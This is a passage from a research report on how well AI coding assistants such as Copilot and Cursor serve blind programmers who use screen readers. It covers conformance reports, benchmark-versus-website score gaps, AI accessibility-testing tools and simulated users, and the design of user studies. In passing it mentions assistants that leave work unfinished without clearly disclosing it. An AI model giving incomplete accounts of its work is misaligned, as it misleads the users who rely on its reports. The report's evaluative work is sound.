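For a blind programmer to get the discount fixed, the model has to change the right line, the editor has to make that change available to the screen reader, and the programmer has to notice it and then make the right decision about it. Chen and colleagues' sessions with Copilot included failures at every stage:

| What has to happen | A failure in the sessions | What tests for it |
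|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | Copilot put invented figures in a report | Benchmarks |
| The interface conveys it | VS Code announced "Progress" while Copilot was waiting for approval | Conformance audits, in part |
| The user perceives it | A participant didn't know about an error in the terminal | User testing |
| The user acts rightly on it | A participant tried to accept a change and opened a new window instead | User testing |

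An interface can present information that the user never notices. The participant who missed the error in the terminal could have read it with a screen reader, but had no reason to look there. An auditor who checked whether the terminal's text was readable would have found no problem.

It is tempting to treat the four stages as a chain and multiply their success rates. But users can repair a model's mistakes, so a wrong answer does no lasting harm if the programmer notices it and asks for another. What matters more is how many errors get through. If the model is right a proportion *c* of the time, and the user catches a proportion *d* of its errors, the share of tasks that end with an unnoticed error is:

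(1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*)

If the model is right 90% of the time, a programmer who catches 80% of its errors has hidden errors in 2% of tasks. One who catches 40% has hidden errors in 6% of tasks, three times as many, although the model's benchmark score is 90% for both. These detection rates are invented, because Chen and colleagues did not measure them for screen-reader users or for the sighted engineers who tried out the tasks.

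### Where the comparison breaks down

Lighthouse can give a perfect score to an unusable page, but it does load the page, and it will flag a chat panel's Send button that has no accessible name. SWE-bench doesn't test a coding assistant's interface at all, because its harness passes text directly to the model.

A model's benchmark score is useless for choosing between two editors that offer that model. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Accessibility Issues with Screen Readers in Cursor*, a blind programmer who used NVDA and JAWS reported being unable to read the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and said VS Code handled them seamlessly. Cursor's makers built it from VS Code's code, and both editors let users choose among several companies' models, so the model is unlikely to explain the difference. In another discussion, *Lack of Accessibility Options*, a reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff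 conceded that accessibility "isn't where it should be right now". These are individual posts, and Cursor may have improved since.

The two kinds of test also differ in what developers fix to raise their scores. A team that raises its Lighthouse score by naming its buttons has made at least a small improvement for screen-reader users. Raising a model's SWE-bench score from 80% to 85% means fewer mistakes for everyone, but it doesn't fix any of the faults in the assistant's interface.

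So the counterpart of an accessibility checker is an accessibility evaluation of the assistant's own interface. Several companies publish something like this.

### What conformance reports cover

In an accessibility conformance report, a company states whether its product supports, partially supports or does not support each WCAG criterion. Most companies use a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), and customers often ask for the completed report before they buy. The evidence usually comes from an audit, so these reports can cover faults that a checker alone would miss.

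In June 2024, GitHub (2024) published a report on Copilot in VS Code, covering the chat pane, the "Ask Copilot" feature and inline suggestions. GitHub's testers used the keyboard, two screen readers, axe, a contrast analyser and settings such as zoom. They found that Copilot supported 43 of the 50 WCAG 2.1 criteria at levels A and AA and partially supported the other seven, including those for keyboard operation, the names and roles of controls, and text contrast.

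A score of 43 out of 50 is less impressive than it looks, because five of the supported criteria concern audio and video, which a chat panel presumably doesn't contain. JetBrains, which makes competing programming editors, marks most such criteria "Not Applicable" instead.

GitHub also lists criterion 4.1.3, on status messages, as supported, yet one of the blind developers in Flores-Saviaga and colleagues' study had to search for Copilot's answer with the arrow keys. Both findings could be correct, because Copilot may have changed between the audit and the session, or because a panel can announce that an answer exists without helping the user get to it.

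The scope is a bigger limitation. The 2024 report doesn't list agent mode, in which many of Chen and colleagues' participants had trouble. Its description of the tests also mentions screen readers only "with Google Chrome", although VS Code is mainly a desktop program. GitHub uses the same wording in its reports on web pages, so this may be standard text rather than an exact account of the testing.

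Two of GitHub's newer reports give the number of issues and their priority. GitHub (2026) found 13 low-priority issues in Copilot for Pull Requests, which reviews proposed changes to code, and none of higher priority. Six of the 13 involved focus order. The other, which GitHub (2026) updated in September, covers the whole GitHub.com website, including Copilot Chat and the Copilot coding agent:

| Report | AI features covered | High-priority issues | Medium | Low |
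|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Pull Requests, July 2026 | Copilot's reviews and their settings | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| GitHub.com, September 2026 | Nine Copilot features, among about 110 parts of the site | 28 | 462 | 1,032 |

The totals for GitHub.com add up the counts for each criterion, so they may count an issue more than once if it violates several. GitHub defines a high-priority issue as one that blocks access to a core function and has no known workaround. Fourteen of the 28 high-priority issues involve keyboard operation. Another 59 issues, rated medium priority, involve status messages, and GitHub says medium-priority issues can cause significant delay or frustration. The published counts aren't broken down by feature, so they don't show how many of the 14 keyboard issues, if any, are in the coding agent.

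A customer can also have trouble finding the relevant evidence. In December 2024, GitHub (2024) issued a report for Copilot Business, the version for organisations. Its scope includes new features such as editing several files at once in VS Code, but for results it refers readers to separate reports on Copilot in five editors. The VS Code report was then six months old and didn't list multi-file editing. By February 2026, GitHub (2026) had an index of 12 reports relevant to Copilot, including one on Copilot CLI, its terminal assistant. For Copilot in Visual Studio, a different Microsoft editor, GitHub sends readers to Microsoft's search page for conformance reports.

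Reports on terminal programs are harder to interpret because WCAG was written for the web. A terminal program could meet nearly every criterion that applies and still flood a screen reader with redrawn text. In March, GitHub (2026) reported that GitHub CLI, a command-line tool without an AI assistant's chat, supported 54 of 55 criteria in WCAG 2.2, all but the one on use of colour. GitHub tested it in a terminal with JAWS and NVDA, and didn't list axe, which needs a web page to run in, among its methods.

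JetBrains lists accessibility conformance reports for 17 products, but has no separate entry for its two AI coding tools, AI Assistant and Junie. Its report on the Python editor PyCharm does describe problems that would affect blind programmers reviewing AI-written code. JetBrains (2025) states that screen readers don't receive the errors, warnings and breakpoints that PyCharm shows in the editor. When PyCharm underlines an agent's mistake in red, a blind programmer therefore has to discover it some other way. PyCharm also doesn't reliably announce that background tasks have finished.

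Google (2024) combined manual testing, automated tools and assistive technology in its audit of Gemini in the Google Cloud console, a website for managing online services. The audit followed W3C's formal evaluation method, which doesn't require testing with disabled users.

Even an up-to-date accessibility conformance report (ACR) may cover little of what is distinctive about an AI assistant. In *What your ACR has to say about the AI panel you shipped* (2026), LoPresti, an accessibility consultant, describes a panel that streams its answer, sometimes rewrites a paragraph already shown, and ends with suggested questions that nobody on the product team wrote. LoPresti complains that the standard template contains nothing about this, even though customers have begun to ask for reports that cover the assistant. Existing criteria do apply to parts of such a panel. But an auditor who tests one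 answer can't know what the model will produce next, and a reply with a clear heading above each file is much easier to navigate than one without headings.

### The same model through two different doors

Several studies have compared benchmark scores with results in a product or when people use the tools. None set out to test screen-reader users, so they can show only that scores may not carry over to these settings, not how much worse the problem is for someone using speech or braille.

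In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to models through the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and through the API, the connection that programs use to send requests to a model. Most benchmarks rely on the API. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, none of which involved coding, and asked each question five times.

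Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. The ranking of the systems often changed too. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On one common-sense reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but lost to it on the website (88.3% to 89.0%).

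The rankings changed most when the systems had nearly equal scores. On a general-knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On a harder test, with scores from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. So a large difference between models probably remains when they are used on a website, but the small differences at the top of a leaderboard may not.

The cause of the gap in accuracy is unclear. Adding approximate copies of the websites' hidden instructions to the API requests barely reduced it, and changing the available settings didn't reliably reproduce the websites' behaviour. Wang and colleagues also couldn't confirm that each website used the same version of the model as the API, so part of the gap may come from comparing different models.

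The study is about whether the output is correct. Before scoring the websites' answers, the researchers reduced them to plain text, which removed the headings, links and code blocks that a screen-reader user might navigate by. The scores changed even though no human users took part and nobody had to find, hear or understand an answer.

### When people have to use the answer

A medical study shows how much can go wrong after that. In 2025, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of invented medical problems, then decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

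When the researchers gave the full descriptions to the models directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. The models alone identified the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in under 44.2%.

Part of this gap arose before the model answered, because people had to decide which symptoms to mention and often left some out. Part of it arose afterwards, because in many conversations the model suggested a relevant condition that the person didn't include in their final answer.

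Programmers can run the code an assistant writes, and experienced ones know more about the task than patients know about medicine. We therefore can't use the trial to estimate the size of any gap for coding assistants. But it does show that a model can perform well alone without measurably benefiting the people who use it.

The closest evidence from programming comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

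The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. But tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

That estimate of a slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment with later tools and estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original group, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but can't say by how much, because its estimates depend on which developers and tasks stayed in the experiment. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't do tasks they were assigned to complete without it. He also warns against treating the 18% as an established productivity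 gain.

The mistaken estimates are still relevant because most of the evidence that blind programmers benefit from assistants is self-reported. METR's developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them any time, even on their own projects. A blind programmer may be right that Copilot makes them faster, but someone would have to time the work to find out.

### Benchmarks that try to include the user

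Some researchers are trying to build the user's experience into benchmarks. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *UXBench* that existing benchmarks largely neglect the quality of the interaction. Their benchmark contains 7,400 cases from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, where users' reactions had shown whether they liked a reply. Several of the researchers work on Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao.

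The most common fault in the failed conversations was excessive length, which takes up more time for someone who has to listen to the reply. In one task, 26 models predicted whether a user had been satisfied. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall accuracy but identified only 61.5% of the exchanges that users had disliked. The models tended to predict that users were satisfied with bad replies, so a benchmark that uses a model as its judge could miss faults that make an answer tiring to listen to.

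UXBench's data may also underrepresent screen-reader users' difficulties. Few people press the dislike button, so the researchers looked for other signs of dissatisfaction. One is sending another message within 30 seconds, too soon to have read the reply properly. A screen-reader user who listens to a long reply for a minute before finding it useless would not trigger that rule.

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and scores what a person does after receiving a model's advice, though the person is played by another AI model in a simulated building. The best assistant, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 41.7% of 120 household and workplace tasks. In the 20 tasks where the simulated person couldn't see, it succeeded in six, while GLM 5.3 Flash, which did worse overall, succeeded in ten. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason not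 to assume that the best model overall is the best for a blind user.

### Is this a job for product testing?

A model developer can reasonably object that interface faults have nothing to do with evaluating models. If VS Code announces the wrong status, Microsoft has to fix VS Code, and changing the model won't help. The difference between Cursor and VS Code supports this view. So does VS Code's history, since the editor became more accessible without needing a benchmark. Zehe recalls in *Visual Studio Code Accessibility is getting better and better* that early versions were largely inaccessible to screen-reader users, and that a vocal community and dedicated people at Microsoft gradually improved the editor.

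The division is less clear in practice, however. The model determines how long a reply is, whether it has headings, whether it contains boxes drawn with punctuation (as Codex's replies did until a user asked it to stop), and whether it discloses that only part of the job was done. Neither an interface test that uses a short, tidy sample answer nor a benchmark that checks only the code would reveal any of this.

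The objection also shows only who should do the testing. Conformance reports are the most visible public evidence of product testing, and they often leave out newer features or cover the assistant together with many other things. Companies may test much more than they publish, as GitHub's research with Fable's disabled testers suggests. But unless they publish the results, a blind programmer can't use them to choose an assistant.

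### Would sighted users find the same failures?

Ordinary user testing might be enough. The Oxford participants missed useful information even though they weren't using screen readers. A company that watched twenty sighted programmers use its assistant would probably discover that it sometimes leaves work unfinished and that its undo button is in an odd place. Fixing those problems would help blind users too.

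But sighted users don't notice when a screen-reader announcement is missing, so they can't report it. If a request for approval appears in the middle of the screen, they see it and answer it. They also don't notice that the keyboard focus has jumped unless they happen to be typing.

It is still unclear how many failures blind and sighted programmers share. Petrie and Kheir's overlap of about 15% comes from a small 2007 study of phone companies' websites, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare the problems that blind and sighted programmers had. Researchers could settle this fairly directly by giving matched groups of blind and sighted programmers the same assistant and tasks. The overlap might be much larger than 15%, since everyone using the same assistant has to deal with the same model's mistakes.

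### Will better models solve the problem?

Models are improving quickly, and a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for programmers to miss. In the earlier example, raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 95% would cut hidden errors from 2% to 1% for the programmer who catches most of them and from 6% to 3% for the one who doesn't, so the second programmer gains more in absolute terms. METR's results are consistent with this, since developers probably went from losing time to saving it within about a year.

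The ratio between the two programmers is still three to one, though, and it would stay there at 99%. It might even grow if the remaining errors were subtle and took careful comparison of two versions to spot, because screen-reader users found that comparison slow. But if an assistant could reliably check its own work and report the result in one clear sentence, comparing the versions by ear would matter less. Programmers would still have to answer requests for approval and find replies, but better models could reduce how often they do either.

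### Did anyone claim that benchmarks measure usability?

SWE-bench is meant to measure whether models can solve real programming problems, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not testing chat panels. Groves defended automated checkers in a similar way. A narrow test can be a very good one. If a model can't fix the discount rule, how well the editor announces the attempt hardly matters.

The problem is how people use the scores. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of APIs and websites, note that benchmark scores inform purchasing decisions and shape public trust. An employer who picks the assistant with the highest coding score for a team that includes a blind programmer is relying on a number that doesn't measure whether that programmer can use the assistant. Carrefour similarly relied on its conformance score in court.

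Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark score also state how they accessed the model and in what setting. For a coding assistant, that would mean naming the editor or terminal program and its version, or saying that the test used neither. This would take almost no effort. An employer comparing two scores would then know if nobody had tried the interface, though the disclosure wouldn't make any assistant easier to use.

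## Can AI-driven testing or simulated users replace screen-reader users?

AI tools can find barriers that rule-based checkers miss, and some do so by operating a real screen reader. But researchers have mostly scored these tools against experts' judgements, which don't show whether the tools find the problems blind people have. The tools are useful before and between tests with screen-reader users, but there is little evidence that they can replace those tests.

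"AI testing" can mean three things. A language model can judge matters that need interpretation, such as whether a text alternative fits its picture. A program can press a screen reader's keys and record which parts of a page it never reaches. Or a language model can play a blind user who attempts a task and reports what went wrong. Papers on these tools usually use "recall" for the share of known problems found and "precision" for the share of reports that are right.

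### Models that judge what rules cannot

*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) combines axe with the language model GPT-4o. Axe applies its usual rules, while GPT-4o receives the page's HTML, a full-page screenshot and a list of the kinds of faults in meaning to look for, such as a vague text alternative or a label that doesn't match its field. The model returns the name of each fault it finds and the code involved. If that code doesn't appear in the original page, the program discards the report as made up.

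On 16 pages, GPT-4o reported 104 faults of meaning, and axe reported 97 of other kinds. Fathallah and colleagues checked the detected faults by hand but didn't list every fault on each page, so they give neither recall nor precision. They say the model occasionally invented faults or blamed the wrong element, and that long pages could overwhelm it. A single screenshot also leaves out menus and dialogs that open only when someone uses the page.

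AccessGuru also repairs faults. Two people with five years' experience in web development and accessibility judged that it had resolved 53 of 55 faults of meaning. It had more trouble with links such as "Click here", partly because it couldn't open the files they led to. The researchers didn't ask blind people whether the repairs helped.

*Enhancing Web Accessibility* (He, Huq and Malek, 2025) describes a tool, GenA11y, that gives the model a narrower task. It takes one WCAG criterion at a time, extracts the relevant parts of the page, and prompts the model to look for violations. On real websites, its precision was about 95% and its recall about 88%. The narrower questions helped the model find many more issues. It found 127 as part of GenA11y, compared with 57 when it received only the raw HTML, according to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026).

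Tests with planted faults give similar results. *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (van de Hoef et al.) summarises one in which GPT-4o with tailored prompts found 88% of the planted violations and Lighthouse found 24%.

These are large improvements on rule-based checking, but the known problems in these tests were WCAG violations. In Power and colleagues' study, a tool that detected every violation of WCAG 2.0 would have found only 42% of the problems that blind people encountered. A language model can comment on matters outside WCAG, such as a long introduction that delays the useful part of a page, but recall for WCAG violations doesn't measure how well it does that.

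### Programs that operate a screen reader

Jain, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Web Application Navigation Barriers for Screen Reader Users*, built a tool called A11yNavigator that tests pages with NVDA. They first watched five blind people use a travel-booking site and noted three ways of moving around: the Tab key, single-letter shortcuts and the Down Arrow. The tool then tests a page in four steps:

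1. It lists everything that a mouse user could click, including any `<div>` with a script attached.
2. It goes through the page in each of the three ways while NVDA runs, and records what it reaches.
3. It reports clickable elements that it never reached.
4. It presses Enter or Space on each clickable element, and reports those whose state doesn't change, such as a menu that stays collapsed.

This method can catch the clickable `<div>` that axe's rule for button names doesn't check. On Stack Overflow, NVDA's single-letter shortcuts skipped the "Log in" and "Sign up" buttons. On the Indian railway site IRCTC, the seat-class menus had correct ARIA but didn't open when the user pressed Enter. WAVE reported neither problem.

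Jain and colleagues ran the tool on 26 popular websites. Three of the researchers and an outside evaluator repeated the steps with NVDA and confirmed 193 of the tool's 207 reports, a precision of 93%. Some of the false reports came from carousels, whose contents changed while the tool was working.

The paper also gives a recall of 98.97%, which is probably too high. The researchers looked for missed issues on only six of the 26 sites and found two, both on ScienceDirect, where the tool had found two others. The reported recall matches 193 / (193 + 2), so the calculation appears to combine the successes on all 26 sites with the misses on six. The paper doesn't name the other five sites, so readers can't work out the correct figure.

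The evaluators confirmed that NVDA skipped an element or couldn't activate it, but they didn't establish that this would stop a blind person. Only seven of the 193 confirmed issues involved elements that the Down Arrow missed. Someone reading line by line could often have reached the others, although this took a median of about 100 key presses per site, compared with about 29 for the letter shortcuts. A beginner who reads every line might therefore find a button that an expert using shortcuts would miss. The five blind participants helped the researchers choose which keys to simulate, but didn't check the results.

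### Agents that look for the faults themselves

A language model that controls a browser could in principle do an auditor's whole job. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, using four web applications, including an online shop and the code-hosting service GitLab. Experienced accessibility reviewers had agreed on 121 issues, and the researchers varied how much they told the agent about each one. The easiest version asked about a specific control, such as whether "Collapse sidebar" worked from the keyboard, while the hardest gave only a broad category such as "Keyboard".

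These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Task | Keyboard | Links | Errors and status messages | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a known issue, given the element and the check | 85% | 65% | 68% | 81% |
| Report it, given only the check | 46% | 56% | 47% | 31% |
| Report it, given only the category | 30% | 35% | 36% | 10% |
| List every issue in the category: recall | 38% | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| List every issue in the category: precision | 31% | 43% | 40% | 3% |

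The focus checks are mostly about whether a user can see where the keyboard focus is, so they matter less to a blind user. But even in the other categories, the agent missed most of the known issues, and most of the issues it listed didn't match a known one. Some of those unmatched issues may have been real faults that the reviewers overlooked.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a record of which controls the Tab and arrow keys actually reached, its recall on keyboard navigation rose from 10% to 67%, and its precision from 47% to 88%. GPT-5.5's success in reporting a named issue fell from 94% to 73% when they added W3C's explanation of the keyboard criterion, and doubling the number of actions it could take had mixed results. The agent apparently needed better evidence of how the page behaved, which a program like A11yNavigator could collect for it. Newer models may be better at collecting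 that evidence themselves.

Ge and colleagues also compared their random-keypress tool, which uses no language model, with an AI agent they adapted for the same job. The agent's precision was 57.2%, against 88.7% for their tool, and it took more than 18 times as long.

### Language models told to act as a blind user

To simulate a blind user, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person ("an NVDA user of average skill") and a task, such as deleting a file. A program sends the model the screen reader's output, the model chooses a key, and the program presses it and returns the next output. This repeats until the model finishes or gives up. The model then describes its difficulties. If the program also supplies a screenshot or the whole HTML, the simulated blind user can in effect see the page.

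Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used part of this method in *ScreenAudit*. They gave language models transcripts of screen-reader output from mobile apps and compared the models' reports with 163 errors that experts had identified. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o found 57.7% of the errors at a precision of 79.7%. With more context in the prompt, it found 69.2%, but precision fell to 72.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 33.7% with either prompt. They describe ScreenAudit as a complement to rule-based checkers and discuss the potential of simulating user testing with language models.

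A simulated user can be convincing without being accurate. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026) describes a system that turns scanner reports into stories about how a disabled person would experience each fault. The study tested whether the stories were accurate and whether they changed stakeholders' views of a fault's severity, using 103 faults that Google's Accessibility Scanner had found in four apps. Such stories may persuade a manager to fix a button, but they can't reveal a barrier that the scanner missed, because each one starts from a scanner report.

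Testing whether simulated users can replace real ones requires comparing the problems they find with those real participants have. *Does GenAI Make Usability Testing Obsolete?* (Pourasad and Maalej, 2024) reports a related comparison for general usability. Pourasad and Maalej built a tool that uses an image-interpreting model to predict usability problems in iPhone apps. They tried it on two apps, which they also assessed with ordinary usability tests and expert reviews. The tool's recall was 35% to 38%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the problems, and its precision was 61% to 66%. However, the tool didn't simulate a user working through a task, the study wasn't about screen readers, and later models may do better.

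The studies compared their tools with quite different things:

| Study | Test set | What the researchers compared the tool with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathallah and colleagues | 16 web pages | No complete list of faults | Not reported | Not reported |
| He and colleagues | Real websites | WCAG violations | About 88% | About 95% |
| Jain and colleagues | 26 websites | Evaluators' own checks with NVDA | Uncertain | 93% |
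| Chen, Dong and colleagues (GPT-5.5, listing keyboard issues by category) | Four web applications | Reviewers' records | 38% | 31% |
| Zhong and colleagues (GPT-4o with more context) | Mobile apps | 163 errors that experts identified | 69% | 72% |
| Pourasad and Maalej | Two iPhone apps | Usability tests and expert reviews | 35–38% | 61–66% |

A fair test of simulated blind users would give them and real screen-reader users the same tasks, then match the problems each group found one by one. It should also record how serious each problem was, because a simulation that found many minor problems but missed the one that kept everyone from finishing would be a poor substitute. Before dismissing problems that only the simulation found, researchers would have to test them with more people, because a small group of participants can easily miss a real problem.

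### What blind participants added to the tools' list

Comparisons suggest that the gap between what blind users report and what other automated tools detect can be large. *Bridging the Gap between Automated Intervention and Actual User Experience* (Huq, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of four Android apps in which blind and partially sighted people reported 39 types of issue. Two automated tools detected only three of those types, along with 11 that the users hadn't mentioned.

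For their own study, Huq, He and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on tools that find or fix problems for screen-reader users on phones, including ScreenAudit. They sorted the issues into 22 types in four categories: labels, navigation, activating controls, and content that changes. They also ran 20 sessions in which blind people used four Android apps, and set tasks that would lead the participants to known types of issue.

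Even so, the sessions revealed problems with feedback, a new category. Power and colleagues had also identified feedback as a gap in WCAG 2.0. A tool can test whether feedback arrives once its developers know to look for it, but in this case it took blind participants to show that the list was incomplete.

### Why a simulated user may not behave like a real one

Language models usually get much more of a page at once than a screen-reader user does. AccessGuru's model receives all the code and a picture of the whole page. In Vass's example of three phone plans, a listener may attach the "Best value" label to the wrong plan because of the reading order, but a model with a screenshot can see which plan the label belongs to. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model only the screen reader's speech, one item at a time. The model still normally has every earlier item word for word, so it can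 compare two versions of a line of code directly, without having to remember one while hearing the other.

Models also don't get tired or lose their train of thought, as one blind developer did while returning from Copilot's chat panel to his code. A researcher could make a simulated user forget earlier speech or give up after a certain number of key presses, but would have to choose that number. Huq, He and colleagues describe a rule that treats more than 15 swipes as excessive, and point out that the rule doesn't settle whether a user would see that many swipes as a problem. Choosing realistic limits would require data from real users, and the limits would differ between beginners and experts.

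The models' training data is another reason for doubt. It probably contains far more guidelines, advice and complaints about screen readers than moment-by-moment records of what blind people pressed and heard. A simulated user may therefore complain about well-known faults, such as missing text alternatives, but not reproduce the stranger things real users do. It seems unlikely to confuse Adobe Flash with a USB flash drive, as one of Aizpurua and colleagues' participants did. This argument is only about what is likely, and it would be weaker if researchers trained models on recordings of real sessions.

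Running more simulations may not help much. The formula for how many participants a test needs assumes that they encounter problems independently. Twenty simulated users based on the same model will miss the problems that model misses, even if one is a 25-year-old JAWS expert and another a 70-year-old beginner with VoiceOver.

Supporters can rightly reply that a tool can find many barriers without resembling a person. A11yNavigator found the unreachable "Log in" button without imitating a person. Resemblance matters when a team wants to know whether people will notice a message, how they will interpret it, or whether they will give up.

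### What automation does better

Even if these tools can't replace people, they can test a website more often than any affordable user study could. A11yNavigator ran unattended on an ordinary computer and took about 234 minutes per website on average. That is too slow to run after every small edit, but a team could run it every night and find out the next morning whether a change had made a button unreachable.

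AI-driven testing can also cover states that participants might never reach. Jain and colleagues tested most of the sites in both the normal desktop layout and the compact one that appears at 400% zoom. On the site of Capital One, a bank, the tool found no issues in the desktop layout but six in the compact one. A user test in which every participant used the desktop layout would have missed those six.

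The best argument for automation may be that it can turn a barrier that a person found once into a permanent test. Ge and colleagues collected failures from 56 studies and sorted them into 13 categories. Where a browser could observe the failure, they wrote a rule about the order of events, for example that keyboard focus must move into a dialog after it opens. Their tool can then apply the rule to any website. Other failures depend on what the user is trying to do or on their assistive technology, so the researchers couldn't write such rules for them.

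The same approach could work for an AI coding assistant. Once a blind programmer reports that their screen reader doesn't announce replies, a developer can write a test that sends a question and checks NVDA's speech for the announcement. The test will fail if an update breaks the announcement again, but it won't find barriers that nobody has thought of.

Other tools make such tests easier to create. Salehnamadi, He and Malek (2023) recorded developers' taps in a phone app and repeated them with assistive technology, though they still considered user studies the most reliable way to assess accessibility. With Taeb, Swearngin and colleagues' *AXNav* (2023), a tester writes instructions in ordinary language. The system carries them out in an app, using Apple's VoiceOver if needed, and makes a video of the result. By default, that video wasn't accessible to screen-reader users, although companies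 commonly employ blind people as accessibility testers. A screen-reader user who advised the researchers asked for the test to run live on a device instead, so they could take control.

### Helping people report what they find

Language models can also reduce the work involved in testing with disabled people. After a session, someone normally has to go through a long recording to work out what needs fixing. In *Automated Generation of Accessibility Test Reports from Recorded User Transcripts*, Huq, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 for this job. Their system, Reca11, gives the model a transcript of the session, the tasks, accessibility guidelines and technical information, and the model lists the issues the tester mentioned. The researchers, one of whom worked at the accessibility-testing company Fable, evaluated it on 36 sessions with three applications.

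In this approach, a disabled person still uses the product and finds the problems, while the model helps document them. An error in the model's list of problems is also easier to correct than a simulated user's mistake, because someone can check the list against the recording.

However, testers don't mention barriers they never noticed, so the transcript leaves them out. Huq, Tafreshipour and colleagues designed Reca11 to extract what testers say, so a researcher who knows what is on the page still has to look for barriers the testers didn't mention.

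## How would one test an AI coding assistant with screen-reader users?

A week of sessions with eight blind programmers would probably reveal many of the common barriers in an AI coding assistant. Preparation takes longer because it involves deciding exactly what to test, finding the programmers, and writing tasks in which the assistant will make mistakes. The two Copilot studies provide much of the method, but neither measured how many of the assistant's errors people missed.

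### Choosing what to test

Copilot runs in several editors and a terminal program, and with many models, so "Is Copilot accessible?" is too vague a question. An employer choosing an assistant needs to test a particular combination, such as one version of VS Code with one model. A team that has redesigned its chat panel needs to test the interface, and a model developer may want to know whether a new model's replies are easier to listen to.

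The operating system and screen reader matter too. Johnson, Begel and colleagues (2022) report in *Program-L* that newcomers who ask for help on Program-L, a mailing list for blind programmers, usually say which screen reader and editor they use, because the answer can depend on the combination.

To separate the model from the interface, a tester has to change one and keep the other the same. Suppose a company has an old and a new chat panel, and can run either with model A or model B. It gives people equally difficult tasks in all four combinations and records the share they complete without help. These results are invented:

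| | Old panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 35% | 80% |

If the company had replaced model A and the old panel with model B and the new panel, it would have seen completion rise from 40% to 80% without knowing why. The other two results show that the new panel helps with either model, while model B helps only in the new panel. Perhaps model B writes long replies with headings, and only the new panel lets people jump between headings. Someone who compared the models only in the old panel would have wrongly concluded that model B was no better for screen-reader users.

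Some products make this comparison easy. Anthropic says that starting Claude Code with `--ax-screen-reader` turns on its screen reader mode for one session, so a tester can run the same version and model with and without it. The tester should check that the mode doesn't also change the instructions the program sends to the model, since that could change the replies. The results would apply only to the terminal, because Anthropic says the mode doesn't affect the chat panel in VS Code. To compare models instead, a tester can keep Copilot's panel the same and choose a different model from its menu.

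Testing all four combinations takes a lot of time. Each participant needs a different task for each combination, because they would remember the solution to a repeated task, and the researcher has to rotate the tasks so that an easy one doesn't always go with the same panel. Most teams will do better testing only the part they are about to change.

### Finding participants

W3C advises matching participants' skills to those of the intended users. For example, an application for a company's accountants should probably be tested with advanced users of assistive technology. Most participants in a test of a coding assistant should therefore be people who program regularly with a screen reader. Some should be new to AI assistants, since many of the tool's future users will be too.

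For one-to-one sessions, the US General Services Administration's *Conducting User Research with People with Disabilities* (2025) suggests six to eight participants. It advises choosing them by what they can do and which assistive technology they use, without asking for a diagnosis. A group of eight could include three NVDA users, three JAWS users and two VoiceOver users, with at least one person who reads mainly in braille. Eight people have a 57% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, so the team should plan further rounds. Published studies with blind or partially sighted people are also small, with a median of 13 participants.

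Program-L is an obvious place to recruit. It had 581 members when Johnson and colleagues studied it, and they asked the moderator's permission first, as anyone recruiting there should. But its members exchange workarounds. One asked how to find out which line of code they were on in VS Code, and learned that Ctrl+G, the command for jumping to a line, also makes the screen reader speak the current line. People who get such advice may get past a barrier that would stop a programmer working alone, so it makes sense to recruit through blindness organisations and accessibility-testing companies as well.

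Social media may be a less reliable way to recruit participants. *Toward Inclusion and Accessibility in Visualization Research* (2022) reports high dropout rates among disabled participants recruited that way. The General Services Administration suggests recruiting 15 to 25% more people than needed, so a study that needs eight participants would recruit nine or ten.

Flores-Saviaga and colleagues paid $50 for a 90-minute session, or about $33 an hour. Chen and colleagues paid $70 for a first session of 110 to 140 minutes, a two-week diary and a half-hour follow-up, plus $10 for a Copilot subscription. That is $25 to $30 an hour before counting any time spent on the diary. These rates are low for experienced programmers in many countries. Paying freelance programmers' rates would be fairer and would probably attract more of the people the study needs.

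### Adding a sighted comparison group

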